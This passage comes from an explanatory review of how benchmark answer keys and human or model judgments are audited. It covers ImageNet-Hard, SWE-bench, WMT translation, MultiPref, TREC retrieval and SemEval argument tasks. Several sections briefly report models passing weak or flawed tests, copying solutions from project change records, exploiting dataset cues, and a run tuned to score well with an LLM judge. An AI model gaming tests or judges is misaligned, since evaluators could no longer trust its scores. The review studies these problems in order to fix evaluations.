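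The other 22 models, which include CLIP, learned from images paired with text, and the corrections changed their results more. Guo compared each model's score on ImageNet-Hard with the score predicted from its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On average, these models scored 3.7 points below the prediction with the original answers and 2.1 points above it with the corrected answers. But they stayed below it on the half with human corrections, so their rise above the prediction depends on labels from AI judges. CLIP was at a particular disadvantage because the benchmark's makers had kept only images on which it disagreed with the label, so it could almost never earn credit by repeating a labeling mistake.

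Choosing images that models fail also explains why so many labels are wrong, since a model can fail an image because the label is wrong as well as because the image is hard. In ImageNet's validation set, 11.1% of labels are wrong, but among the 1,892 images that all 66 tested models got wrong, 61% are. Guo found that each time a stricter filter halves the number of remaining images, the share with wrong labels grows by a factor of about 1.4. Checking the remaining images by hand may prevent this. For ImageNet-A, another benchmark of images that models fail, people picked out clear photographs after the filtering. In a sample of 140 of its images that a human annotator could judge, 10% had wrong labels, no more than in ImageNet.

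### Unit tests as an answer key

On SWE-bench, systems fix reported problems in real software. The answer key is a set of unit tests, which are short programs that check whether the code behaves correctly. These tests can be too weak to catch faulty fixes or so strict that they reject good ones.

In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for faulty fixes that had passed the original tests. In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The original test covered only data with values missing from both variables. A fix from an IBM system passed this test but stopped with an error when values were missing from only one variable.

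To find such cases, the researchers had a language model write extra tests, then ran them on the official fix and on every submitted fix that had passed. When a submitted fix behaved differently from the official one, two people reviewed the tests and the submitted fix to decide whether the original tests had been too weak. They found weak tests in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. The researchers also repaired the program that reads the test results, which had recorded other log text as test names. Together, these changes exposed 345 faulty fixes that had counted as correct, 176 in Lite and 169 in Verified.

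Ranks changed for 18 of the 44 entries in Lite and 11 of the 45 in Verified, but the moves were small. In the paper's ordering of the Lite entries, no system moved more than three places and only 12 of the 946 pairs swapped, so tau is about 0.97. At the top of Verified, Amazon's system had led devlo's by 55.0% to 54.2%, a gap of only four tasks, which is well within what chance can produce on this leaderboard. Amazon's system lost seven fixes and devlo's lost three, which left them tied at 53.6%.

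This is what the formula predicts for a key with few errors. With weak tests in 5.2% of the tasks, as in Verified, a system would need an advantage in m 18 times as large as its deficit to overtake another. But Yu and colleagues examined only fixes that had passed, so they could take credit away from bad fixes but could not restore it to good fixes that the tests had rejected.

### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

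OpenAI examined the rejected fixes. It had helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to deal with this problem. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that required the exact wording of a warning, which developers had agreed on in a discussion the AI system could not see. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500 that seemed sound.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many flawed tasks had survived this review. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the 138 tasks, was a test that required details of one particular solution. For example, one test called a function named get_annotation, which doesn't appear in the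 task description, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked repairs to two other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and Guo's results suggest that flaws are more common in such tasks. It represents 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500, not counting any flawed tasks among those OpenAI didn't review. Even 16% is more than the 5% to 10% that the research organisation Epoch AI had estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

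OpenAI also found a reason for m to differ between models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them required an option called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had an option by that name. A model trained on the later code can guess such hidden requirements, so it can solve more of the flawed tasks than an equally capable model that wasn't. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to do the same.

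The benchmark's makers have kept it running. The SWE-bench website still presents Verified as a "human-validated subset" for "reliable evaluation" and maintains its leaderboard.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The top score had reached 80.3%. A model that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests may have accepted incomplete fixes on some of these tasks.

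Others had already raised doubts about SWE-Bench Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes an engineer who had audited the whole set, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable, and reported this to the maintainers but got no reply. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

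OpenAI's two audits estimate how many tasks are flawed, which is good evidence that the scores were misleading. The audits don't recompute the rankings, so they don't show that the wrong model came first.

### Choosing which items to check

Estimating how much of an answer key is wrong requires a random sample. Jin and Zhu found flaws in 48 of the 100 questions they sampled from BIRD's development set, which implies that between about 38% and 58% of the whole set is flawed. Checking the items that systems fail finds errors faster, but it gives little information about the rest of the key.

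Correcting only some of the errors in an answer key can favour one system. Suppose 50 of the 500 answers in a key are wrong, and systems A and B are equally accurate. Each gives the right answer on 35 of the 50 and repeats the key's mistake on 5. B is right on the 5 items where A repeats the mistake, and A is right on the 5 where B does. Correcting the whole key gives each system a net gain of 30 items. But if the auditor checks only the items on which A got no credit, A gains 35 items and keeps the 5 it was wrongly credited with. B gains only 30 and loses its own 5, for a net gain of 25. A now leads by 10 items, or 2 percentage points, only because of which items the auditor checked.

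An organiser could easily end up correcting the answer key only on items that one system got wrong, because developers look into their own system's failures and report the faulty answers. The organiser can accept such reports but should then check the other items in the same way. If that is too much work, the organiser can safely skip items on which every system gave the same answer, because correcting them changes all the scores equally. A better option is to check a random sample of the remaining items and rank the systems only on the items checked.

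### Reviewing and correcting an item

At least two people should judge each item without seeing the systems' answers or each other's verdicts, and someone else should settle disagreements. Jin and Zhu had two people assess every question that an AI tool had flagged, and all four researchers discussed the disputed ones. But the reviewers started from the tool's report, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, by contrast, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and formed their own view from the description, the tests and the official fix before they consulted the AI analysis.

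Reviewers make mistakes too. To measure them, Guo hid 30 images whose correct labels were already known, and 20 repeats, among 450 items given to a volunteer annotator. The annotator never rejected a correct label but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong ones they felt able to judge. The annotator had found wrong labels in 41% of a sample of ImageNet-Hard's images from other sources. Allowing for missed errors raises this to 57%, but the interval is wide (40% to 90%) because there were so few known cases. The annotator also marked 28% of all items as unclear, some of which a second reviewer might have resolved.

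Some items have more than one defensible answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a physics question about metal fatigue that requires assuming a maximum number of load cycles. The official answer assumes ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, and a system that uses it gets no credit. An organiser can accept both answers or drop the question. Replacing one answer with the other would only change which systems benefit.

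The organiser should settle these rules before recomputing any scores and correct every confirmed error, regardless of which systems gain. Someone who watches the leaderboard while making corrections may stop looking for errors once the result seems right. Publishing the list of changes with the old and new scores lets others check for this. Jin and Zhu released two corrected versions of BIRD Mini-Dev, one with only the SQL repaired and one with the questions clarified as well, so later researchers can see how much the results depend on whether the questions are clarified.

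### AI models as auditors

Answer keys are hard to audit when the questions need experts. Humanity's Last Exam, a test for advanced AI systems, has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 specialists, according to Epoch AI, and few people can check more than a small part of it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* reports a close review of 99 of its physics questions, which found that 16 had official answers that were wrong or physically impossible. *HLE-Verified* (2026) describes an audit that judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately. Among the items it classed as problematic, most questions were sound, but only about half the answers were fully valid, and more of the worked solutions were invalid than valid. The auditors labeled many components "uncertain".

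AI models can do much of the searching for errors in an answer key. Jin and Zhu's tool, built on OpenAI's o3, tests a reference query by running smaller queries on the database and then writes a report. It flagged 274 questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, and people confirmed 228 of them (83%). It found 138 of the 161 errors from an earlier human audit and 90 new ones, and cost an average of $0.44 per question. On Spider 2.0-Snow, people confirmed 89% of its flags.

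In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each task. This process classed 200 tasks as broken, while engineers who reviewed the same 286 classed 249 as broken. They disagreed most about tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which the engineers named as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks and the AI-assisted review in 4.1%. The agents were useful but missed some problems that people saw, particularly flaws that raise systems' scores.

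In Guo's tests, the reliability of AI auditors varied with the images they checked. Guo asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether labels were correct and counted a label as wrong only if both rejected it. On ImageNet images that strong models tend to fail, 86% of the labels that both rejected were wrong, and these made up 68% of all the wrong labels. On random ImageNet images, the figures dropped to 68% and 47%. On ImageNet-A, the two models caught only 1 of the 14 errors that the human annotator had found, so an organiser who relied on them alone would have concluded that the dataset was almost free of errors. An AI auditor is therefore worth testing first on a sample of the same data that people have already checked.

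A much simpler method can also narrow the search. Guo ranked ImageNet's images by how much confidence 66 ordinary classifiers had in the official label. Among the 4% with the lowest confidence, 58% of the labels were wrong, close to the 61% among images where all 66 classifiers disagreed with the label. Any organiser with the systems' outputs can make a similar list for people to review, provided that many different systems contribute and no single system determines which items are on it.

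An AI auditor can also favour particular competitors. In Guo's study, three of the 103 ranked models had supplied alternative labels for the two judges to consider. After the corrections, those three gained 9.6 points on average, while other top models gained 8.7. That 0.9-point difference is larger than many of the leads on the leaderboards in this section. An organiser can avoid it by keeping competing systems out of the audit.

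## Replacing the human judgments

Many different translations of a news article or replies to a chatbot user can be good, so these tasks have no answer key to correct, and organisers ask people to judge the outputs. A later researcher can have other people judge the same outputs, which may change the ranking, much as a change of annotator reordered some medical imaging rankings. The new judges often differ from the old ones in training, instructions and the material they see, so finding out why the order changed takes some work.

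### Translators re-judge WMT 2020

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-judge outputs from WMT's 2020 campaign in two language pairs, English to German and Chinese to English. They picked ten sets of translations for each pair. Humans produced three of the German sets and two of the English sets, and machine translation systems produced the rest.

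WMT's own judges had rated sentences from 0 to 100. For English to German, researchers and translators compared each output with the source. For Chinese to English, crowd workers compared it with a reference translation and didn't need to know Chinese. After quality checks, an average of less than one rating per sentence remained. The new judges were six professionals for each language pair. They worked through whole documents, and three of them judged each sentence.

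The translators used a method called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). They highlighted up to five errors in each sentence and gave each one a category and a severity, which determined its penalty:

| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Sentence too garbled to mark individual errors | 25 |
| Major error in meaning or grammar | 5 |
| Minor imperfection | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
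| Matter of taste | 0 |

A sentence with one mistranslated word (5 points), one awkward phrase (1 point) and one misplaced quotation mark (0.1 points) gets 6.1 points. A system's score is its average over all sentences, and lower is better. Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it gave the best balance between a stable ranking and one that separates the systems.

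In English to German, the three human translations took the top three places. One of them rose from 10th to third. Its writers had paraphrased an existing translation as heavily as they could. The researchers suspect that less skilled judges prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. The top machine system also changed, from OPPO to Tohoku-AIP-NTT. Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings of the ten translations is only 0.29.

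For Chinese to English, the researchers also had crowd workers and a separate group of translators rate the outputs on a simple scale from 0 to 6. These are the ranks from all four evaluations:

| System | WMT 2020 | Crowd, 0–6 | Translators, 0–6 | Translators, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| VolcTrans | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| WeChat AI | 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
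| Tencent | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| OPPO | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| THUNLP | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| DeepMind | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| DiDi NLP | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Online-B | 5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Human B rose from ninth to second, and DiDi NLP fell from second to ninth. Among the nine translations with a rank in both the first and last columns, half of the 36 pairs changed order, so tau is 0.

The two groups of translators agree almost perfectly although only one marked errors, so the better judges probably matter more than the elaborate method. Better judges don't explain DiDi's fall, since crowd workers also put it ninth on the simple scale. Those workers saw the Chinese source, while WMT's crowd workers saw a reference translation, which may have favoured DiDi. Luck may also have played a part, because WMT's average ratings for the eight machines were within 1.5 points of each other on the 100-point scale, so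 small changes could move a system several places.

The gap between people and machines is much more certain. The human translations into English scored 3.43 and 3.62, and the best machine scored 5.03, where lower is better. Anyone who used WMT's ranking to argue that machines now translated Chinese news better than people would have been wrong by the translators' standard.

That standard also reflects a choice, because MQM scores depend mostly on major errors, and most of those are errors of meaning. When only fluency errors are counted, the best machine system for English to German was eTranslation, which WMT had ranked ninth of the ten.

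### Scores that depend on the other systems

WMT's ranking had another weakness that better judges alone would not have fixed. Some judges are stricter than others, so WMT standardised the ratings by subtracting each judge's average and dividing by the standard deviation of that judge's ratings. The resulting z-score is the number of standard deviations a rating is above or below that judge's average.

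*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) gives a small example of how z-scores can go wrong, because the same rating can get a different z-score depending on the other sentences in the batch. If a judge rates four sentences 25, 50, 50 and 75, a rating of 50 gets a z-score of 0. If the batch includes a terrible translation and the ratings are 0, 25, 50 and 75, the 50 gets 0.39. If it includes an excellent translation and the ratings are 25, 50, 75 and 100, the 50 gets −0.39.

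This would even out if every judge saw a similar mix of systems. In 2019, however, WMT began showing judges whole documents translated by one system so they could consider context. A batch held about 100 sentences, which was often too few to include a document from every system. Some machine translation systems therefore shared batches with human translations more often than others did, which lowered their z-scores. Judges also rated different systems on different documents, some of which were harder to translate.

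Knowles recomputed rankings from 2018 to 2020 without the ratings of human translations. If the z-scores corrected only for strict and lenient judges, the remaining systems would have kept their order, but the order changed in 18 of the 25 rankings based on whole documents and 4 of the 21 based on isolated sentences. Removing the top system instead changed 17 of the document rankings and none of the sentence rankings. Many of the changes were swaps between systems ranked close together.

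The choice of scale may have decided which machine ranked best for English to German in 2020. Tohoku-AIP-NTT had a higher average rating than OPPO (88.6 against 87.4), but OPPO ranked above it because it had the higher z-score. The translators later preferred Tohoku-AIP-NTT. VolcTrans, the Chinese to English winner, had a statistically significant lead over every other system, but it lost that lead when Knowles artificially lowered the ratings of the human translations. VolcTrans was still the best machine in the MQM ranking, so WMT may well have picked the right winner on weak evidence.

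Freitag and colleagues avoided the problem by having each translator rate all ten versions of the same documents. The strictest Chinese to English translator gave 26% more penalty points than average and the most lenient gave 29% fewer, but each affected all ten systems alike. Freitag and colleagues estimate that a reliable MQM ranking (an expected tau of 0.9 with the ranking from their full results) would need 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. WMT had collected about 2,035 per system for Chinese to English.

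MQM is slow and needs trained specialists. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) proposed a cheaper method in which judges mark errors as major or minor, without a category, and then rate the translation from 0 to 100. On 12 systems and one human translation from WMT 2023, it was faster than MQM and about as good. Professional translators used it to judge the WMT 2024 outputs, according to *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). Annotators have also judged top systems using MQM with the 2021 weights, according to *Learning from others' mistakes* (2024).

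WMT's judges still miss many errors. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), highly skilled translators re-annotated outputs that these judges had already marked. The translators found 90% of the errors the judges had marked, while the judges had found only 21% of the errors the translators marked. Two automatic error detectors found between 33% and 44%. People who mark more errors will also match more of anyone else's, so the 90% doesn't prove that all the extra errors are real.

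### Crowd workers and experts

Expert judges don't always change the ranking. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two experts had judged each comparison, and even the experts disagreed with each other on half of them.

To avoid breaking ties, Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. The groups gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Yet the six models ranked in the same order whichever group's verdicts Jha used. In a second dataset, with six other models, two groups of judges named opposite winners on 8.5% of comparisons and again ranked the models identically.

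Disagreements that favour a model on some items and hurt it on others cancel out in its average. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. The difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Two neighbouring models swap places when the lower-ranked one gains on the higher-ranked one by more than the gap between them. This happens about 6% of the time when the gap is 4 points and about 35% of the time when it is 1 point.

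More models in the same range of scores means smaller gaps and more neighbours that can swap. If p is the chance for one pair, K is the number of models and the pairs are independent, then

chance of at least one swap = 1 − (1 − p)^(K − 1)

Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the range of scores that the six had covered. The last column here adds the chance that the second model overtakes the first, from the same assumptions:

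| Models | Gap between neighbours (points) | Any swap | Top two swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% | 6% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% | 20% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% | 34% |

Changing the judges will almost certainly change the order somewhere on a leaderboard of 20 models, but the top two would keep their order about two-thirds of the time.

The 28% is probably too low for the six models, whose gaps were uneven (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points). The closest pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping, and applying the formula to all five gaps gives about 60%. Jha also got 28% from a bootstrap, but the bootstrap redraws items from data in which the order happened to stay the same.

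Some of the shift between the groups may not come from expertise, because two groups of crowd workers would also disagree. Even the same people's judgments vary. *The Accuracy Evaluation Shared Task as a Retrospective Reproduction Study* (Thomson and Reiter, 2022) compared three rounds in which the same three annotators looked for errors in basketball reports written by the same three systems. The average number of errors was steady across the rounds, but the counts for individual systems varied more.

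### Documents that nobody judged

In search, the main difficulty is that people judge only a small part of the collection. TREC's pooling method counts every document outside the pool as irrelevant, so a later system gets no credit for relevant documents that none of the original systems found.

Suppose the original systems all matched words, and the best returns six relevant documents in its top ten. A new system that matches meanings returns a top ten with four documents that assessors judged relevant and six that nobody judged. The old system wins, with a precision of 0.6 against 0.4. If an assessor then reads the six unjudged documents and finds five relevant, the new system wins by 0.9 to 0.6.

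MS MARCO tests how well systems find passages that answer questions typed into Bing. It has 8.8 million passages, but 94% of the 6,980 questions in its development set have only one official answer. An assessor chose it from ten passages that Bing had found, picking one that answered the question but was not necessarily the best. A system scores 1 on a question if it ranks the official passage first, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/10 if tenth. The leaderboard uses the average of these scores, called mean reciprocal rank.

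In *Shallow pooling for sparse labels* (2021), Arabzadeh, Vtyurina and colleagues suspected that systems had started to find better answers than the official ones. They asked crowd workers to compare the official answers with the first passages returned by a system that was then 30th on the leaderboard. On the 5,112 questions where the two differed, the workers preferred the system's passage 59% of the time. A system that always put the official answer first would have had a perfect score, even though people would have liked its results less than those of the 30th-ranked system.

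The researchers then chose 500 questions and had crowd workers compare the official answer with the passages that the stronger systems had ranked first. They made the most preferred passage the new answer and rescored 16 systems. The new ranking had a tau of 0.65 with the old one. The previous leader fell to seventh, and the system that had been third moved to first. The new leader used a different training method from most of its rivals, and the researchers worried that the leaderboard had hidden a promising approach.

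The 0.65 overstates the agreement, most of which comes from the same ten systems ranking in the top ten under both the old and new judgments. Among those ten, 19 of the 45 pairs changed order, so tau was only 0.16. Part of the change may come from asking the judges a different question. The original assessors looked for a passage containing an answer, while the crowd workers chose the better of two passages.

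Missing judgments don't always favour the old winner. In the Touché 2020 task, systems search 382,545 short texts from debating websites for arguments on questions such as whether to ban bottled water. BM25, a word-matching method from the 1990s, beat every neural system that researchers later tried. The organisers had pooled for judging only the top five results from each of 12 submissions, most of which used word matching, so the 49 questions had an average of 45 judged documents each.

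Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models*, found that between 60% and 78% of each system's top ten results had no judgment. They also noticed that the neural systems tended to return very short texts, including one that consisted of the word "Pass". They removed texts of less than 20 words, then had people with debating experience judge 1,064 new results, about 78% of which were relevant. The scores below are for nDCG, a metric that gives more credit for relevant documents near the top and has a maximum of 1:

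| System | Original data | Short texts removed | New judgments added |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
| CITADEL+ | 0.339 | 0.362 | 0.703 |
| SPLADEv2 | 0.272 | 0.326 | 0.679 |
| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

Every score rose sharply, and BM25 stayed first, increasing its lead over the runner-up from 0.028 to 0.067. More than half of BM25's results had also lacked judgments, so it gained nearly as much from the new judgments as the neural systems did. Below it, DRAGON+ rose from fourth to second and TAS-B from last to fourth. Removing short texts caused two of the four swaps, and the new judgments caused the other two.

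These cases seem to support a warning in *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) that collections built with older methods may be unfair to neural systems. In *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin tested this on a TREC collection from 1999. They ran three neural systems and two versions of BM25 on its 50 topics. TREC assessors then judged 3,842 documents ranked near the top by these five systems or by 1999 submissions left out of the original pools.

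Only 158 of the new documents, or 4%, were relevant. The researchers ranked the 129 old submissions and the five new ones with and without the extra judgments, and tau between the two rankings was above 0.99. None of the three neural systems moved by more than one place. Tau alone wouldn't show this, because with so many old systems in the list it would be high even if the neural ones had moved a long way.

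The main difference from Touché is the depth of the pools. In 1999 the assessors judged the top 100 documents from each of 71 submissions, or about 1,740 documents per topic. Thirteen of the submissions to that year's task used manual searches, which found many relevant documents that the automatic systems missed. Voorhees and colleagues tested how much this mattered by removing the documents that only the manual searches had found. The collection lost almost a fifth of its known relevant documents, but tau was still at least 0.98.

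The neural systems ranked only 51st, 84th and 96th of 134 under the extended judgments, partly because the researchers had trained them on MS MARCO and not adapted them to news. A better system might find more unjudged documents, but Voorhees and colleagues think it is unlikely to find enough to matter. The method is difficult to copy today because a modern collection would need very large pools. The 1999 collection, with about 525,000 documents, is small by current standards.

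### Language models as judges

A language model could judge every document a new system returns, whenever the system appears. It could also judge newly written answers, for which TREC's current methods can't reuse old judgments. In 2024 TREC tried model judging on systems that find passages for a language model to use in its answers, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared human judgments with those from a model-based tool called UMBRELA. The two sets of judgments produced very similar rankings of 77 submissions from 19 teams, although people were stricter. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the tool could replace fully manual judging.

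A 2025 TREC task on helping readers assess the trustworthiness of news gave mixed results. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) reports a tau of 0.68 between the model's and the human rankings of 33 submissions to one part of the task, and 0.87 for 26 submissions to the other. Agreement on single documents can be much lower. TREC's 2025 RAG track invited teams to submit automatic relevance judgments, and the best of 36 submissions agreed with the human assessors only 30% to 34% of the time, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026).

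Poor judgments can still produce a good ranking of systems because errors cancel out in the averages, as they did in MultiPref. For the same reason, a method with no skill can score well. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) kept an initial set of human judgments and labeled every other document irrelevant. The resulting ranking still had a Spearman correlation of 0.70 with the fully human one on two metrics. A model judge has to clearly exceed that baseline before its agreement with the human ranking is good evidence of skill.

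Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that UMBRELA's ranking matches the human one least among the top systems, where agreement matters most. Tau was 0.89 over all the 2024 submissions but only 0.51 among the 20 that people ranked highest, so about a quarter of the pairs within those 20 changed order. The system that UMBRELA ranked first was fifth in the human ranking, and the system that people ranked first was sixth in UMBRELA's. As *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out, including systems of widely varying quality can inflate a judge's overall correlation, much as outliers did for translation metrics.

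Some drop is unavoidable, because the best systems are close together and people had judged only 27 topics. Another 27 topics, or other human assessors, would also have reordered the top 20. The objection would be stronger with a figure for how well two groups of human assessors agree on the same 20 systems. *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar weakness in five years of TREC data, using correlations that give more weight to the top of the ranking. However, the people and the model had judged different topics, which may explain part of the disagreement. In *Improving the Reusability of Conversational Search Test Collections* (2025), by contrast, a model's judgments put the ten best systems from a 2023 TREC task in the same order as people's judgments did on one metric.

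Model judges may also agree more with one group of people than with another. Jha had three open models judge a sample of the MultiPref comparisons, and all three agreed more often with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 4 to 7 percentage points. A reported 80% agreement between a model and people therefore depends partly on which people the researchers hired.

A more serious problem arises when competitors use the judge in their own systems, as happened with automatic metrics in translation. A University of Waterloo team entered a run in the 2024 track to demonstrate this. The team gathered documents from 15 preliminary runs and had GPT-4o choose the best documents. The run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under those of human assessors.

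Using a model this way can make a search system better, so it isn't necessarily cheating. When Clarke and Dietz reordered every submission's results by UMBRELA's judgments, scores on the human judgments rose too. But UMBRELA's judgments no longer distinguished the improved systems. Twelve of them scored above 0.95 on its judgments and only 0.68 to 0.72 on the human ones. Tau fell to 0.63 among the top 60 systems and to −0.40 among the top five, where the model's ranking was closer to the reverse of the human one.

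*LLMs as Assessors* (2026) works towards a compromise in which people judge only the documents the model rates with low confidence. That could save most of the labour, but it would not catch a run like Waterloo's, which consists of documents that a language model has already rated highly.

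## Testing whether systems can score without the intended skill

A system can match a correct answer key, or get high ratings from expert judges, without having the skill the task is meant to test. It may instead rely on a shortcut, a pattern in the data that predicts the right answer for reasons unrelated to that skill. If the true statements in a reading test tend to be longer than the false ones, a system that always picks the longer statement will beat chance without reading the passage.

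Researchers can look for shortcuts by hiding a part of the input that the skill requires, such as the passage, and checking whether systems still beat chance. They can also enter a deliberately crude system and see how high it ranks. Both tests can reveal a shortcut, but they don't measure how much the competitors relied on it. To measure that, researchers have to rebuild the items so that the shortcut no longer leads to the right answer, then run the competitors on them. Only this last test also produces a new ranking.

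### An argument test that rewarded "not"

In SemEval-2018 Task 12, systems had to identify the unstated assumption, or warrant, that connects a reason to a claim. This item comes from the test set, with the reason slightly reworded:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Claim | Google is not a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use its search engine |
| Correct warrant | Other search engines don't redirect to Google |
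| Wrong warrant | All other search engines redirect to Google |

The wrong warrant reverses the argument. If every other search engine redirected to Google, people couldn't really avoid it, and the claim would fail.

Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018), in *SemEval-2018 Task 12*, ranked 21 systems on 444 such items. GIST won with 71.2%, compared with 60.6% for the runner-up, and its lead over every other system was statistically significant. Only the top three systems did significantly better than random guessing.

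The organisers had paid online workers to write the wrong warrant first. Workers then changed it as little as possible to produce the right one, often by adding "not". Habernal and colleagues found a negation in the correct warrant of all 32 items that every system got right, and in the wrong warrant of the 13 items that no system got right. Significance tests can't detect this problem, because new items written in the same way would contain the same pattern.

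In *NLITrans at SemEval-2018 Task 12*, Niven and Kao (2018) had already tested their own system, which came fourth. When they left out the claim, accuracy dropped only a little. Nobody can tell which warrant is right without the claim, so they suspected that their system wasn't learning the intended task.

The following year the same two researchers measured how useful such cues were. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, counted the items in which a word appears in one warrant but not in the other, and defined two quantities:

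coverage = items with the word in exactly one warrant / all items

productivity = share of those items in which the warrant with the word is correct

The word "not" has 64% coverage and 61% productivity. A system that picks the warrant with "not" and guesses on the remaining items would score 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5, or about 57%. But productivity is 52% on the test items alone, so the same rule would score less than 52% there. "Not" was a strong signal in training, but a system needed other cues to do well on the test. Niven and Kao found many weaker cues, including "is", "do" and "are".

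They then trained the language model BERT on the task 20 times from different random starting points. Its best run scored 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. When they trained it on the warrants alone, without the reason or the claim, its best run still scored 71%. The best run scored 75% with the reason added back and 73% with the claim added back. Niven and Kao added these gains of four and two points to the 71% and concluded that cues explained the whole 77%.

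That sum is unreliable because it combines the best runs of different experiments. BERT often failed to learn anything from such a small dataset, and its median score was lower with the warrants and the reason (57%) than with the warrants alone (68%).

The rebuilt test set gives firmer evidence. For each item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the correct answer switched. For the claim that Google is a harmful monopoly, for example, the correct warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Each warrant is now correct in one item of a pair and wrong in the other, so a system that looks only at the warrants gets one item of every pair right and scores exactly 50%.

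BERT, trained on the original items, scored at most 53% on this mirrored set and 50% on average. Niven and Kao report that every model they retested fell to chance, which left no meaningful ranking, but they printed figures only for BERT. They concluded that BERT had "learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what BERT learned from 1,210 training items full of cues, but it doesn't establish what BERT could learn from better data. BERT did beat chance when they trained it on mirrored items too, which they attributed to further cues linking words in the claims to words in the warrants.

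Niven and Kao did not retest GIST, so their study left open whether the competition's winner had depended on the same cues. Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, settled this by rebuilding six of the entries and running them on both versions:

| System | Official rank | Original items, rerun (%) | Mirrored items (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
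| GIST | 1 | 71.4 | 50.0 |
| BLCU NLP | 2 | 64.2 | 46.6 |
| ECNU | 3 | 58.3 | 49.8 |
| NLITrans | 4 | 62.3 | 55.5 |
| SNU IDS | 12 | 54.3 | 50.3 |
| TakeLab | 16 | 54.1 | 52.3 |

Kendall's tau between the last two columns is −0.33, but this means little because the mirrored set has only 888 items. That gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, and five of the six systems score within roughly two standard errors of 50%. The exception is NLITrans, Niven and Kao's own entry. It may have learned something about arguments, or, if Rodrigues and colleagues trained it on mirrored items, it may have picked up the cues that link claims to warrants.

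### A crude system among the authorship verifiers

Authorship verification is the task of deciding whether the same person wrote two texts. PAN, a series of shared tasks on text forensics, ran competitions on it from 2013 to 2015. In *Bias Analysis and Mitigation in the Evaluation of Authorship Verification* (2019), Bevendorff, Stein and colleagues built a verifier called "Basic and Fairly Flawed". It counts the three-character sequences in each text and compares the counts using six standard formulas. An off-the-shelf classifier then takes as input the six results and the difference in average sentence length between the texts.

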